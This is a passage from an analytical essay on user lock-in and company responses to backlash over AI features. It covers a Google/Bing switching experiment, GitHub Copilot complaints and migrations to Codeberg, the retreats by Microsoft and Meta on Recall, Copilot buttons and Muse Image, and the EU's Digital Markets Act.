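Opening the code would help users of a site like Instagram less than it helps users of Firefox, because a browser works equally well whether one person uses it or a million do. A copy of Instagram would start with no photos and no users, and this network effect means most forks would fail even if Meta allowed them. On platforms that connect people, closed code is probably a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of getting everyone to leave together.

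### Why people stay with Google

People who switch search engines don't leave a network of friends behind, and switching takes a minute or two, yet Google still has about 90% of the world market. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses a field experiment with Google and its main rival, Microsoft's Bing, to find out why.

In spring 2024 the researchers recruited US desktop users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. A browser extension recorded everyone's searches, and the 1,461 people who kept it installed for two months made up the final sample. About 96% of them used Google at the start. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups.

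| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | Stayed at about 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | Rose from 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 73% during the two days, about 40% after four weeks |
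| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | 60% during the two weeks, 22% at the end of the study |

Hardly anyone in the active-choice group left Google once somebody walked them through changing the setting, which suggests that the trouble of changing it was not what had kept them there. The researchers estimated that switching costs were negligible.

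The switch-bonus group faced the same choice after two weeks of using Bing, and a third of those who had switched kept it. Most of those who later explained why said Bing was better than they had expected. Many people had been staying with Google because they had never tried Bing and underrated it.

The default-change group had also tried Bing, but nobody reminded them to choose again, and their use of Bing stayed well above that of the switch-bonus group. When the researchers asked them why they still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it. From the whole experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never consider which search engine they use.

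Google's users were also less attached to it than its market share suggests. An offer of $1 gave Bing 31% of searches for two weeks, and the researchers estimated that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would want $3.20 to switch. But $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%, so some people strongly prefer Google. In the researchers' model, removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market from 11% to 24%. Google would keep about three-quarters of the market because people like it better.

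Inattention protects a company mainly from users who are mildly annoyed by an AI summary, because furious users are already paying attention. Inexperience with rival products may protect it from furious users too. If they wrongly believe that every rival is worse, they will complain but stay.

The experiment also gives companies an argument for turning AI features on by default. Some people who would never have chosen Bing liked it after using it, and the same may be true of an AI assistant. But the company's usage figures would count these people together with those who never got round to switching the assistant off, and in the survey those two groups were about the same size.

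Search engines are among the easiest software to leave. The participants in this experiment had no contacts or files to move, and they were younger and better educated than US adults in general. Moving a photo library or a company's records must be harder, so the negligible switching cost found here is better read as a minimum for software than as a typical value.

### When a product gets worse and people stay

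Allcott and colleagues also tested how people respond to a worse product. For half of those offered $10, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Clicks on the top link fell from about 24% of searches to 8%. People who saw normal results raised their rating of Bing relative to Google by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, while those who saw reversed results raised it by 0.16.

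People noticed the difference, but few left because of it. Reversing the results lowered Bing's market share by 3.4 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could be as large as nine points. These people were new to Bing and may have had low expectations, so long-standing users might react differently.

In 2024 a US court ruled that Google was a monopolist that had acted anticompetitively. The ruling described internal experiments in which Google found that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue. A company in that position has little reason to fear losing searches by putting an unpopular AI answer above its results.

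The court also found that Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices, a good indication of how much it thinks a default is worth. In the experiment's sample, about 73% of people who used Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, searched with Bing, compared with about 1% of Chrome users, whose default is Google. Some people may choose Edge because they already like Microsoft's products, but 14% of the Bing users moved to Google when the researchers asked them to choose.

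Allcott and colleagues argue that Google's default status works mainly by keeping people from ever trying Bing. Bundling an AI assistant with a popular product could likewise keep people from trying rival assistants. Bundling also means that people who don't want the assistant may have to refuse it more than once. The developer Andi McClure uninstalled the extension for GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, from Microsoft's code editor, then found that a Copilot icon had come back.

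### GitHub's users try to block Copilot

People outside a GitHub project contribute to it by opening issues (bug reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). In May 2025, GitHub began letting people write issues with Copilot. McClure asked for a way to block Copilot-generated issues and pull requests, and more than 500 people had voted for the request by 20 May, according to *Open Source Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2025).

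By September it was the most popular community discussion of the past twelve months. The second most popular asked GitHub to let users disable Copilot's code reviews. Slashdot's *Some Angry GitHub Users Are Rebelling Against GitHub's Forced Copilot AI Features* reports that GitHub had answered neither. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes one small change made in August, after which Copilot's agent would act on a comment only if someone with permission to change the code mentioned it by name.

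GitHub made larger changes in 2026. In February, its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that maintainers could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June, GitHub let maintainers cap how many pull requests each outsider could have open, and *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced that they could also limit new issues to collaborators.

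These settings keep out people's submissions along with AI-written ones. A newcomer who finds a serious bug can't open an issue about it if the project accepts issues only from collaborators. One developer called the February change "anti-OSS", meaning hostile to open-source software, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). The developer wanted GitHub to detect pull requests from AI agents and let maintainers block only those, much as McClure had requested nine months earlier.

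GitHub presents the problem as one of volume. Its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million by the middle of 2026. This view is reasonable, because a block on Copilot wouldn't stop anyone from pasting in text from another chatbot, whereas the cap on pull requests applies whichever tool a person uses. Pull requests from Copilot also count towards the cap. Maintainers of several large projects welcomed it.

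But GitHub also chose the solution that restricted Copilot least. Copilot keeps all its functions, while maintainers have to choose between receiving unwanted submissions and losing some good ones. Developers had been asking for years for a way to turn off pull requests, so the complaints about Copilot don't fully explain the new settings.

GitHub has backed down much faster on other occasions. In March 2026, developers found that Copilot had inserted tips promoting tools into more than 11,000 pull requests, some written by people who did not know Copilot could edit their text. TechSpot (2026) reported that GitHub executives began to undo this within hours of wider press coverage. A GitHub product manager admitted it was "the wrong judgement call", as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub*.

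Then on 20 July GitHub released Code Quality, a service for business customers that automatically asked Copilot to review each pull request. Eighteen days later GitHub (2026) changed the automatic reviews from opt-out to opt-in, explaining that users had said adding a reviewer should be their choice. It left alone any settings that customers had edited themselves.

GitHub gave up little money either time. The tips can't have earned much, and customers could still order automatic reviews. Some customers had a financial reason to object to reviews they hadn't requested, because GitHub (2026) had announced in April that each Copilot review would start using minutes on GitHub Actions, the metered service that runs projects' automated tests. Three weeks after the retreat, GitHub (2026) removed the size limit on pull requests that Copilot could review and offered customers additional paid reviews.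 Users had changed how Copilot reviews started but had not slowed the product's growth.

### What a project can take with it

Programmers who dislike GitHub's AI features can move their code easily. GitHub is built around Git, a program that records every change to a project, and each full copy of a project contains its whole history. One commenter on Slashdot estimated that moving the code to another host takes about 20 seconds. Another replied that this estimate leaves out the automated tests and other workflows, which somebody has to rebuild.

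In November 2025, the programming language Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg, a non-profit code host. Zig's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) gives faults in GitHub Actions as the main reason. Zig's founder expected fewer AI-written issues as "a bonus", since Zig bans them and GitHub had been urging people to write issues with Copilot. Zig might well have left even if GitHub had never added Copilot, though journalists and other developers have treated the move as a protest against AI.

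Zig moved its code and history to Codeberg but left its existing issues on GitHub, and it numbers new issues from 30,000 to avoid confusion with the old ones. It also risked losing the donations it received through GitHub Sponsors. According to BestHub, these were its largest source of income in 2024, at more than $170,000. Zig asked those donors to move to another service, but some probably won't get round to it, just as many people in the search experiment never switched back to Google.

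Gentoo, a Linux distribution, is a clearer case of leaving because of AI. Slashdot's *Gentoo Linux Plans Migration from GitHub* quoted its statement that it planned to move "mostly because of the continuous attempts to force Copilot usage". heise online's *Too much Copilot* reported that Gentoo opened its pages on Codeberg in February 2026 as the first step in a gradual move. But Gentoo had much less to lose than a project that relied on GitHub for everything, because it had always kept its main code and bug reports on its own servers and used GitHub only for copies and outside contributions.

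Neither project could take GitHub's audience with it. GitHub passed 150 million developers in December 2024, according to its announcement *Github Copilot now available for free*, while Codeberg had just over 200,000 accounts a year later, according to Wikiwand. Some developers may have accounts on both sites, and many accounts on either are probably idle, but the gap is still very large. One Slashdot user had originally joined GitHub because contributors found emailing changes too much trouble. Another thought that any project without worldwide recognition was "more or less invisible" outside GitHub.

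An example with invented numbers shows how this can hold people in place even if they would all like to leave. Suppose each maintainer values being free of Copilot at $50 a year and values a host's audience at $200 a year if every developer is there, or at half that if half of them are. A maintainer who leaves alone gains $50 and loses $200. If a share f of developers has already moved, leaving pays when

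200f + 50 > 200(1 − f)

which means that f must be more than 37.5%. Below that share, each maintainer does better by staying, even though all of them would be $50 better off if they moved together. Above it, the rest have a reason to follow.

The network effect that protects GitHub could also make users leave quickly, though nothing so far suggests that this is close to happening. A large project that leaves can take others with it. One Slashdot commenter had a GitHub account only to report bugs in the game engine Godot and would close it if Godot moved. Projects that leave can keep a read-only copy on GitHub, as Zig did, so that people still find them.

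### The limits of the alternative

Codeberg can't take in everyone who is tired of Copilot. It runs on donations, and its *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* says a type of storage drive it once bought for €700 now costs €3,700. AI companies' crawlers also strain its servers by reading every page of every project, including old versions of files that haven't changed. Codeberg allows private projects only in limited cases, which rules it out for most businesses.

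In July 2026 Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144 to exclude projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI, as OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) reported. Codeberg has said that it won't search for offenders and that projects with an active community are unlikely to be affected. A month later SourceHut, a smaller host, announced in *ToS changes and LLMs* (2026) that it would also change its terms to restrict such tools.

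These rules may be what the people who left GitHub over Copilot want, but they are less attractive to a programmer who uses AI tools every day and objects only to having Copilot's reviews imposed on a project. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, wants GitHub to have serious competition but finds the rule too vague, because he could no longer say what percentage of his recent code he had written himself. He expects people with moderate views to leave Codeberg.

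If Ronacher is right, GitHub's strongest critics have made it harder for its moderate critics to leave. The strongest critics took their criticism with them when they left, as Hirschman feared, and they also helped to shape the main alternative. Moderate critics' projects might not be welcome there, which makes their threats to move less credible.

Unlike GitHub, Codeberg lets anyone who joins its association vote on its rules. But only about a thousand active members were entitled to vote in July, so a few hundred people decided for more than 200,000 accounts. Ronacher prefers a predictable host to a democratic one, and many businesses would probably agree.

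### When somebody else is the customer

GitHub has given its business customers more control over Copilot than it has given the maintainers who filled its forum with complaints. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecations and changes to Copilot code review* (July 2025) promised that large companies would soon be able to disable Copilot reviews for everyone. Two months later, users in the second most popular discussion on the site were still asking for a way to turn them off. GitHub's *Blocking agentic features in your enterprise* now explains how a company can use two switches to block both the reviews and Copilot's agent in all its projects, even for people who pay for Copilot themselves.

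GitHub also treated individual and business customers differently when it changed its rules on data. According to *Copilot's April 24 Data Policy* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026), GitHub has trained its AI models since 24 April 2026 on what individual subscribers and free users type into Copilot, unless they opt out. Redact's *How to Stop GitHub Training AI on Your Code* explains that companies with business subscriptions don't have to opt out, because their contracts forbid such training without their agreement.

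This fits the earlier prediction that business customers get larger concessions than free users, but the people who work for a business don't necessarily have more influence. The employer controls the setting and may want Copilot on when its programmers want it off. A programmer who hates the assistant can't cancel the subscription, and few people would change jobs over it. One Slashdot commenter made the same complaint about Microsoft's meeting program Teams, which people use because somebody above them chose it.

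Employees can still complain, and an employer may listen if the tool slows them down. But their complaints have to go through a manager who may be judging the product by its price or security, so they may never reach Microsoft.

Advertising also separates users from buyers. A person who is annoyed by an AI feature on Instagram but keeps scrolling still sees the adverts, so Meta loses nothing from the annoyance itself. A company funded by advertising has to worry when people spend less time on its site or when advertisers object. A campaign that embarrasses a few large advertisers may therefore achieve more than a petition signed by a million people who intend to keep using the site.

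### What AI is worth to the owner

In the earlier calculation, the critical exit share was about 9% for a company that makes $20 on each user and another $2 from the AI feature. A large technology company may expect other benefits from the feature, such as training data, an advantage over rival AI developers, or a higher share price. If the company values these at another $5 per user, the feature is worth $7 per user, and the critical exit share rises to 7/27, or about 26%.

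Microsoft has many reasons to value Copilot highly. In 2025 it moved GitHub into CoreAI, its AI engineering group. TechRadar's *Angry GitHub users want to ditch Copilot features "forced" upon them* reports that by then Copilot had 20 million users and nine in ten of the hundred largest US companies were using it. The journalist Thomas Claburn thought that Microsoft and its rivals were making AI hard to avoid because they had billions in spending to recover. *AI op out is a lot like a free U2 album*, by the programmer jsr6720, quotes Claburn and adds that it is easy to reach 20 million users with something that appears in every app.

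That criticism matters for the calculation because the company may estimate the strategic gain from usage figures that its own defaults have inflated. Turning Copilot off would at least lower those figures, but complaints can't easily correct them, since a person who complains and leaves it on still counts as a user.

### Do large companies have more to lose?

A large company can lose more users than a small one, and GitHub's reaction to the Copilot tips shows how closely such companies follow what people say about them. The dominant airlines in the Twitter study were also more likely to reply to passengers. Size therefore seems to make a company more sensitive to criticism.

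Size alone doesn't change the critical exit share, however. A company with a thousand times as many users loses a thousand times as much when 5% leave, but it also earns a thousand times as much from the feature.

Size matters more for the cost of a concession. Suppose building and maintaining an off switch costs $1 million a year. In the earlier example, where 20% of users object and 3% would leave without a switch, offering the switch gains the company 26 cents per user before that expense. A company with 100 million users would gain $26 million and should build it, while one with 100,000 users would gain only $26,000 and shouldn't. Larger companies can also afford full-time staff to read complaints, and they get more press coverage when they ignore complaints.

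Market power matters because it lowers the share of users who would leave. If users have nowhere better to go and that share falls to 0.5%, the switch loses money, as the earlier table showed, and the loss grows with the number of users. A large company should therefore make concessions quickly when users can easily leave, but if they are captive, it should be quick to apologise and slow to give up anything valuable.

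A platform's size and the difficulty of replacing it often go together, but not always. ChatGPT is vastly larger than calibre but much easier to replace. In response to criticism, OpenAI promised to amend a military contract, while calibre added a setting that hides some menu entries. A small firm that sells record-keeping software to a few hundred dentists may have more power over its customers than OpenAI does, if moving the records to another program would take each dentist a year.

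GitHub is large and hard to leave, and its responses to complaints are consistent with both facts. It quickly noticed the complaints about tips and automatic reviews, and it gave up little by addressing them. McClure asked for a way for any maintainer to refuse Copilot's work while still accepting other people's. GitHub took nine months to offer a substitute, which left Copilot unchanged.

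## When Microsoft and Meta retreated, and what they kept

Most people would find Windows or Instagram harder to leave than GitHub. A Windows user may have to replace programs as well as learn a new system, and Instagram has a strong network effect. Microsoft and Meta still changed AI features after an outcry, which suggests that dominant firms can't simply ignore complaints. Meta removed one function completely within days, while Microsoft's changes were mostly smaller than headlines made them sound.

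### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a main attraction of its Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed to run AI models. Recall takes screenshots every few seconds and uses AI to make them searchable, so that a user can find, for example, a recipe they saw last week. Security researchers found that malware could copy the whole record, including any private messages shown on the screen. The backlash forced Microsoft to postpone Recall for a year while it dealt with the flaws, according to Windows Central's *You won*. Microsoft also encrypted the record and made Recall opt-in.

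This was a large concession from a company whose customers could hardly leave. Unlike most critics of AI features, though, the researchers could demonstrate the fault. When someone complains that an assistant is annoying, Microsoft can point to other people who like it. But nobody wants a thief to have their screenshots, and businesses that buy thousands of Windows licences have secrets to protect.

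In 2024 Microsoft promised to build its Windows assistant, also called Copilot, into notifications and the Settings app. Windows Central later reported that Microsoft set those plans aside soon after it delayed Recall, and that they never reached even a preview. User pressure may have stopped these features before launch, but the article's sources describe a company busy repairing Recall, so Microsoft may just have been short of time. It later added other AI features to Settings and File Explorer, mostly without the Copilot name.

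### From the "agentic OS" to the March pledge

In November 2025, the president of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, posted that Windows would become an "agentic OS", an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks for the user. Thousands of people replied, and nearly all of them hated the idea. Many were already angry about the Copilot buttons that Microsoft had spent the past year adding to Windows' built-in programs.

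In December, Microsoft made a small concession by making the AI Actions in File Explorer's right-click menu optional, as Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Actions in context menu* (2025) reported. Windows Central then reported, citing people familiar with Microsoft's plans, that the company had paused work on new Copilot buttons and was reviewing those in Notepad and Paint. The sources described the review, but the journalist seems to have inferred its link to November's replies.

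Davuluri officially announced the retreat on 20 March 2026. In Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), he promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. He said his team had spent months analysing feedback, and he had met a group of Windows testers in Seattle the night before. The Copilot promise was one of seven changes. Others involved the position of the taskbar, the timing of updates and the speed of File Explorer.

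An entry point is only a way into a feature, so Microsoft could keep this promise without removing any AI function from Windows.

### What happened to the buttons

The table grades the changes to Windows since November 2025 by the kinds of concession described earlier.

| Date | What Microsoft changed | What remained | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Made the AI Actions in File Explorer's menu optional | The actions, for anyone who wants them | Off switch for one menu |
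| Spring 2026 | Replaced Notepad's Copilot icon with a pen labelled "Writing tools" | The AI writing functions | Change of label |
| Spring 2026 | Removed a Copilot button from the Snipping Tool | Copilot elsewhere in Windows | Change of placement |
| August 2026 | Disabled the "Ask Copilot" box on the taskbar | The Copilot app | Temporary withdrawal of a trial |
| Due by December 2026 | Announced that eight Copilot actions would leave File Explorer's menu | One menu entry that can do similar jobs | Change of placement |

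Notepad users could already hide the Copilot icon, but many wanted Microsoft to remove it, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft starts to scale back Copilot integration in Windows 11*. The new label helps people who were tired of seeing the word "Copilot", but not those who don't want AI in a plain text editor.

The "Ask Copilot" box on the taskbar was an optional replacement for the Windows search box, and only a small group of people had it, most of them business customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature to "incorporate feedback"* quotes Microsoft as saying that it was disabling the box "temporarily" to update it and respond to feedback, which it didn't specify. Microsoft was also merging its consumer and business Copilot apps, and it had dropped the consumer version of the box months earlier. The merger explains why Microsoft disabled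 the box at least as well as complaints do. Microsoft announced the combined app in September in a post that Windows 11 Forum republished as *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*.

Microsoft's removal of eight actions from File Explorer may increase the use of AI, although it sounds like the largest retreat in the table. The actions included summarising a document, comparing files and extracting text from an image. *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11 y retira 8 funciones* (Miranda, 2026) describes their removal as a new phase of Microsoft's plan to reduce AI in Windows, but Microsoft told administrators that it was simplifying how people use Copilot with their files.

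Microsoft's explanation seems closer to the truth. As Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026) explains, the old actions were available only to Copilot Premium users, and only for files synced with OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. Those users will still find the actions in OneDrive's own window. The replacement is a single menu entry, "Ask Copilot", which works without Premium. It also works on files stored only on the user's computer, by first uploading a copy to OneDrive. The menu will have fewer AI entries, but more people will be able to send more of their files to Copilot.

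The entry appears only if the Copilot app is installed, so uninstalling the app should remove it. In June, however, Microsoft installed the app automatically for some users.

Microsoft planned to start removing the eight actions in mid-November and finish in December. As of early December, no report seems to have confirmed that it had carried out this concession.

The anger continued after the pledge and the changes. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features*, published in October, also describes an outcry over a Microsoft executive's remark that AI had helped the Windows design team work faster. Some critics were calling the company "Microslop". Changes to Windows features can't satisfy people who object to Microsoft's use of AI in its own work.

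### Why Microsoft gave ground

Microsoft credited its users' feedback, but it had other reasons to change course. The analyst Helm (2026), in *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break*, writes that every Microsoft product team had been devoting money, engineers and screen space to promoting the company's AI strategy, a burden Helm calls an "AI tax." Two events in early 2026 might have persuaded the Windows team to stop. A faulty update broke many computers, and Microsoft had to recall it twice. Then holiday sales figures confirmed that AI features and Copilot+ PCs had not raised sales of Windows on new computers.

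The faulty update explains the promises about reliability better than it explains the promise about Copilot. Disappointing sales are directly relevant to the Copilot promise, but they aren't an alternative explanation to complaints, because they make the same complaints more persuasive. If the $2 feature in the earlier example turns out to be worth only 20 cents per user, the critical exit share falls from about 9% to about 1%.

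Helm also writes that Microsoft sees AI features as a way to show investors that its spending on data centres can pay off, so a Copilot button may have some value to the company even if the button doesn't increase computer sales.

Windows Central reported that Microsoft was continuing as planned with AI tools for developers, a project called Agentic Workspace, and Semantic Search, which looks for meaning as well as exact words. If Microsoft had mainly wanted to save money, it would probably have cut some of this work too. Instead it cut back on the buttons that people could see and complain about, which suggests that complaints had a real influence on the March pledge. They had much less influence on the plan that set off the November protest, since Microsoft was still preparing Windows for AI agents.

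### Less than 77 hours of account tagging

Meta announced Muse Image, its new image generator, at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2026. Less than 77 hours later, at 3:45 p.m. on 10 July, Meta added a note to the announcement that people could no longer tag public Instagram accounts to use their photos.

Instagram users who wanted to opt out of Meta's AI image tool had to find the setting under "Sharing and reuse" in the app, according to the Washington Examiner's *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (2026). Public Citizen objected in *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy* that images people had already made would remain after a user opted out.

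Hannah Einbinder, an actor in the television series *Hacks*, urged people on Instagram to turn the function off, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did the same on 9 July, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). The talent agency CAA complained directly to Meta on behalf of its clients, Tubefilter (2026) reported. Allegra Spender, an Australian member of parliament, said she had opted out, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026).

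Meta at first defended the feature. On 10 July, Axios reported that the company had not changed its policy and was pointing to protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Alexandr Wang, the head of its AI laboratory, said Meta was being thoughtful about the next steps. Meta withdrew the feature the same day.

CAA, SAG-AFTRA and an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had all asked for opt-in, so Meta conceded more than they demanded when it withdrew the function. Opt-in would have made the function almost useless. If one account owner in twenty had opted in, a user who wanted a picture of a particular friend could have made it about one time in twenty, and a picture of two friends who decided independently about one time in 400. Meta would also have had to ask Instagram's users for permission to use their faces, which would have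 kept the dispute going. Withdrawal was quicker and gave up little more than opt-in would have.

### What stayed of Muse Image

Meta kept everything else in Muse Image. People can still try hairstyles on their own photos, for instance, or have Meta AI redesign a room using products from Facebook Marketplace. Meta also went ahead with plans to offer the generator to advertisers through Advantage+ creative, its set of automated tools for making adverts, and said a video generator was in development.

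According to PPC Land, people can also still upload a photo of someone and have the generator put that person into a new picture. Someone could presumably save a stranger's Instagram photo and upload it, though Meta's rules on images of real people would still apply. The withdrawal makes this less convenient, and Meta no longer invites people to do it.

Meta didn't say how many pictures people made during those three days. The law firm CMS wrote in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that even people who had opted out couldn't be sure whether Meta would delete earlier images of them.

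Meta also didn't promise to stop turning AI features on by default. In late June, the outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled its advertising account in a different AI tool without its knowledge. The tool had deformed a bicycle in a photograph, and the altered image ran as an advert on Instagram for about a week before REI's staff noticed. When Meta announced Muse Image, it didn't say whether advertisers would have to opt in. By the end of March, more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making adverts, so the company has much more at stake in advertising tools than it had in account tagging.

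### Why Meta withdrew the function

Meta defended the feature and reversed course in the same week. Neither the law nor the cost of running the feature changed in that time, so by the test set out earlier, complaints are the most likely cause of the reversal.

It is harder to say whose complaints mattered. *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) credits users, CAA and SAG-AFTRA together, and all three acted within the same three days. Organised groups have some advantages over individual users. CAA's clients pay it to protect their interests, which avoids the collective-action problem. Both organisations can also attract press coverage and pay lawyers, and neither has to persuade anyone to leave Instagram.

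Meta withdrew the function for everyone, although it could have excluded only famous people's accounts. This suggests that it was worried about more than Hollywood. But CAA and SAG-AFTRA had both asked for a default that would protect all users, so exempting only actors might not have satisfied them.

Meta also had good reason to fear lawsuits. The Biometric Information Privacy Act in Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect certain biometric data, such as a scan of someone's face. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over voiceprints that began in May, lists Meta's earlier settlements under the Act, including $650 million over a Facebook feature that recognised faces in photos and suggested whom to tag, and $68.5 million over Instagram. A court would have to decide whether making an AI image from someone's photos involves the kind of scan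 the Act covers.

Legal risk can lead Meta to withdraw a feature even when users like it. Biometric Update reported that in 2022 Meta removed some face filters and avatars because of biometric lawsuits and said it was working on an opt-in version. But by July 2026 Meta's lawyers had known about the Illinois law for years, and the company had launched account tagging anyway. So the law alone doesn't explain why Meta changed its mind in three days. The outcry may have made a lawsuit look more likely, since thousands of people were saying publicly that they had never consented.

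Meta's legal trouble over AI and people's photos continued after the withdrawal. In September a law firm announced another suit under the Illinois Act and California's publicity rights laws, according to a press release on the Orange Leader newspaper's website.

Low use is a poor explanation for Meta's retreat. Three days is very little time to judge whether people want an image tool, and a company that had merely lost interest in it wouldn't need to say it had "missed the mark". Low use is more plausible in the case of the Windows buttons, some of which had been in place for a year or more, but Microsoft hasn't published figures on how many people clicked them.

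### What made withdrawal cheap

Account tagging was a small part of Instagram, so Meta could remove it without damaging anything else. To illustrate why this matters with mostly invented figures, suppose a platform has a billion users and earns $20 a year from each, and a tagging function adds half a cent per user. The critical exit share is then 0.025%, or one user in 4,000. Even a platform whose users are nearly all captive might lose that many.

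The function in this example earns $5 million a year. At the discount factor used earlier, its earnings in all future years are worth $45 million today. If the company's lawyers estimate a 10% chance of another $650 million settlement, the expected cost is $65 million, and the company should withdraw the function even if no users leave. If a feature were worth $7 per user, the same company could lose about a quarter of its users, or pay several such settlements, before the feature stopped being worthwhile.

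Market power lets a company keep a feature that users dislike, but gives it no reason to keep one that earns almost nothing. The common claim that dominant platforms can ignore user backlash therefore fails for account tagging. It is more accurate for Copilot as a whole, which Microsoft kept developing while it rearranged the buttons.

The early date also helped. After three days, few people can have come to depend on account tagging, and advertisers didn't have Muse Image yet. The Google Earth feature that Stan describes lasted only one day before Google withdrew it. A company that waits longer may face a second outcry from people who like the feature, as OpenAI did before it restored its GPT-4o model. Microsoft may have kept the eight File Explorer actions in OneDrive's window because they were more than a year old when it announced their removal from the menu. Critics therefore probably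 have the best chance of getting a feature withdrawn in its first few days, before it has many users.

Account tagging also had identifiable victims. Kovid Goyal could tell calibre's users to ignore the AI menu entries, because a person who never clicked on them lost very little. Meta could not give the same answer about Muse Image, because users could make pictures of people who might never have heard of it, and those people bore the risk.

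Recall shows that a serious and identifiable danger isn't enough to make a company drop a feature that matters to it. Researchers had shown how an attacker could steal people's screenshots, which is at least as alarming as a fake picture. But Microsoft was using Recall to sell a new class of computers, so it spent a year repairing the feature. Windows Central reported that Microsoft later concluded Recall had failed in its current form but was still looking for ways to develop the idea, possibly under another name.

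## Laws that give users a way to refuse or leave

In June 2026, three months after promising fewer Copilot buttons in Windows, Microsoft began installing a separate Copilot app on business customers' computers unless their administrators opted out. It excluded customers in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If European law was the reason, it spared those customers an automatic installation that complaints had not prevented elsewhere.

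### The Copilot app and its European exception

The Microsoft 365 Copilot app combines search, chat and AI agents for people who use Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs. Microsoft first told administrators on 12 September 2025 that the app would be installed automatically (Microsoft, 2025). It paused the rollout in March 2026, then updated the notice in June to schedule the restart for mid-June to mid-July (Microsoft, 2026).

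In its documentation, Microsoft attributed the pause to "a technical issue." Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) instead presents the restart as a return to old habits after public pushback. The pause came four days before the Windows pledge, so complaints may have played some part. But Microsoft resumed with the same default three months later, which fits a technical fault better than a change of mind.

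The automatic installation covers only the commercial versions of the office programs and skips computers that get new features twice a year. Anyone who uninstalls the app won't get it again automatically. The exemption for the European Economic Area (EEA) depends on where the customer is based, so a French company's computers are exempt even in the United States, while an American company's computers in France are not. Exempt companies can still install the app by other means. The app is therefore opt-in for employers in the EEA and opt-out for employers elsewhere, and employees don't make the decision in either case.

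The exception also covers only the separate Copilot app, not the Copilot buttons inside Word and Excel. Windows Latest found that the controls for those buttons are spread across several administrative pages, privacy settings and individual programs. Someone who wants none of the buttons may have to untick a box in each program on each computer.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't explain the exception. Journalists suppose that competition law is the reason, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft вернула ИИ-помощника Copilot в Windows 11, но не в Европе* (2026). The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets special duties for the largest platforms, is the obvious candidate, but Microsoft reports that its duties under the Act apply to Windows and LinkedIn, not to its office programs. Microsoft also tends to name the Act when it is the reason for a change, as in *Updates to Windows for the Digital Markets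 Act* (2025), which announced that Europeans could uninstall the Microsoft Store. Unlike the Copilot exception, those Windows changes depend on the region a person chose when setting up the computer, as Microsoft explains elsewhere.

General competition law seems a more likely reason. On the day Microsoft first announced the installation, the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepted Microsoft's promise to sell cheaper versions of its office suites without the meeting program Teams. That ended an investigation into bundling, and Microsoft had good reason to avoid another one over Copilot. This evidence is circumstantial, and privacy law is another possible reason. Microsoft at first withheld Copilot in Windows from Europeans for privacy reasons, according to TechRadar's *Copilot AI could soon be available*.

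### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, whereas competition authorities usually act after a company has done something wrong, and their investigations can take years. Most of the duties took effect in March 2024. A company normally qualifies as a gatekeeper if it has either annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which reviews the Act's first two years, counts seven gatekeepers with a total of 23 services.

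| Article | What a gatekeeper must do | How it helps a user |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Ask before combining personal data from different services | Refuse one use of data and keep the service |
| 5(8) | Not make people sign up for a second listed service to use the first | Avoid some bundles |
| 6(3) | Let people uninstall non-essential apps and change defaults, and show some of them a choice of browsers, search engines or virtual assistants | Leave one app without leaving the device |
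| 6(7) | Give rivals free access to features of its operating system or virtual assistant | Find a rival that works as well |
| 6(9) | Let people move their data elsewhere, free and continuously | Lose less by switching |
| 6(13) | Not make it needlessly hard to stop using a service | Cancel more easily |
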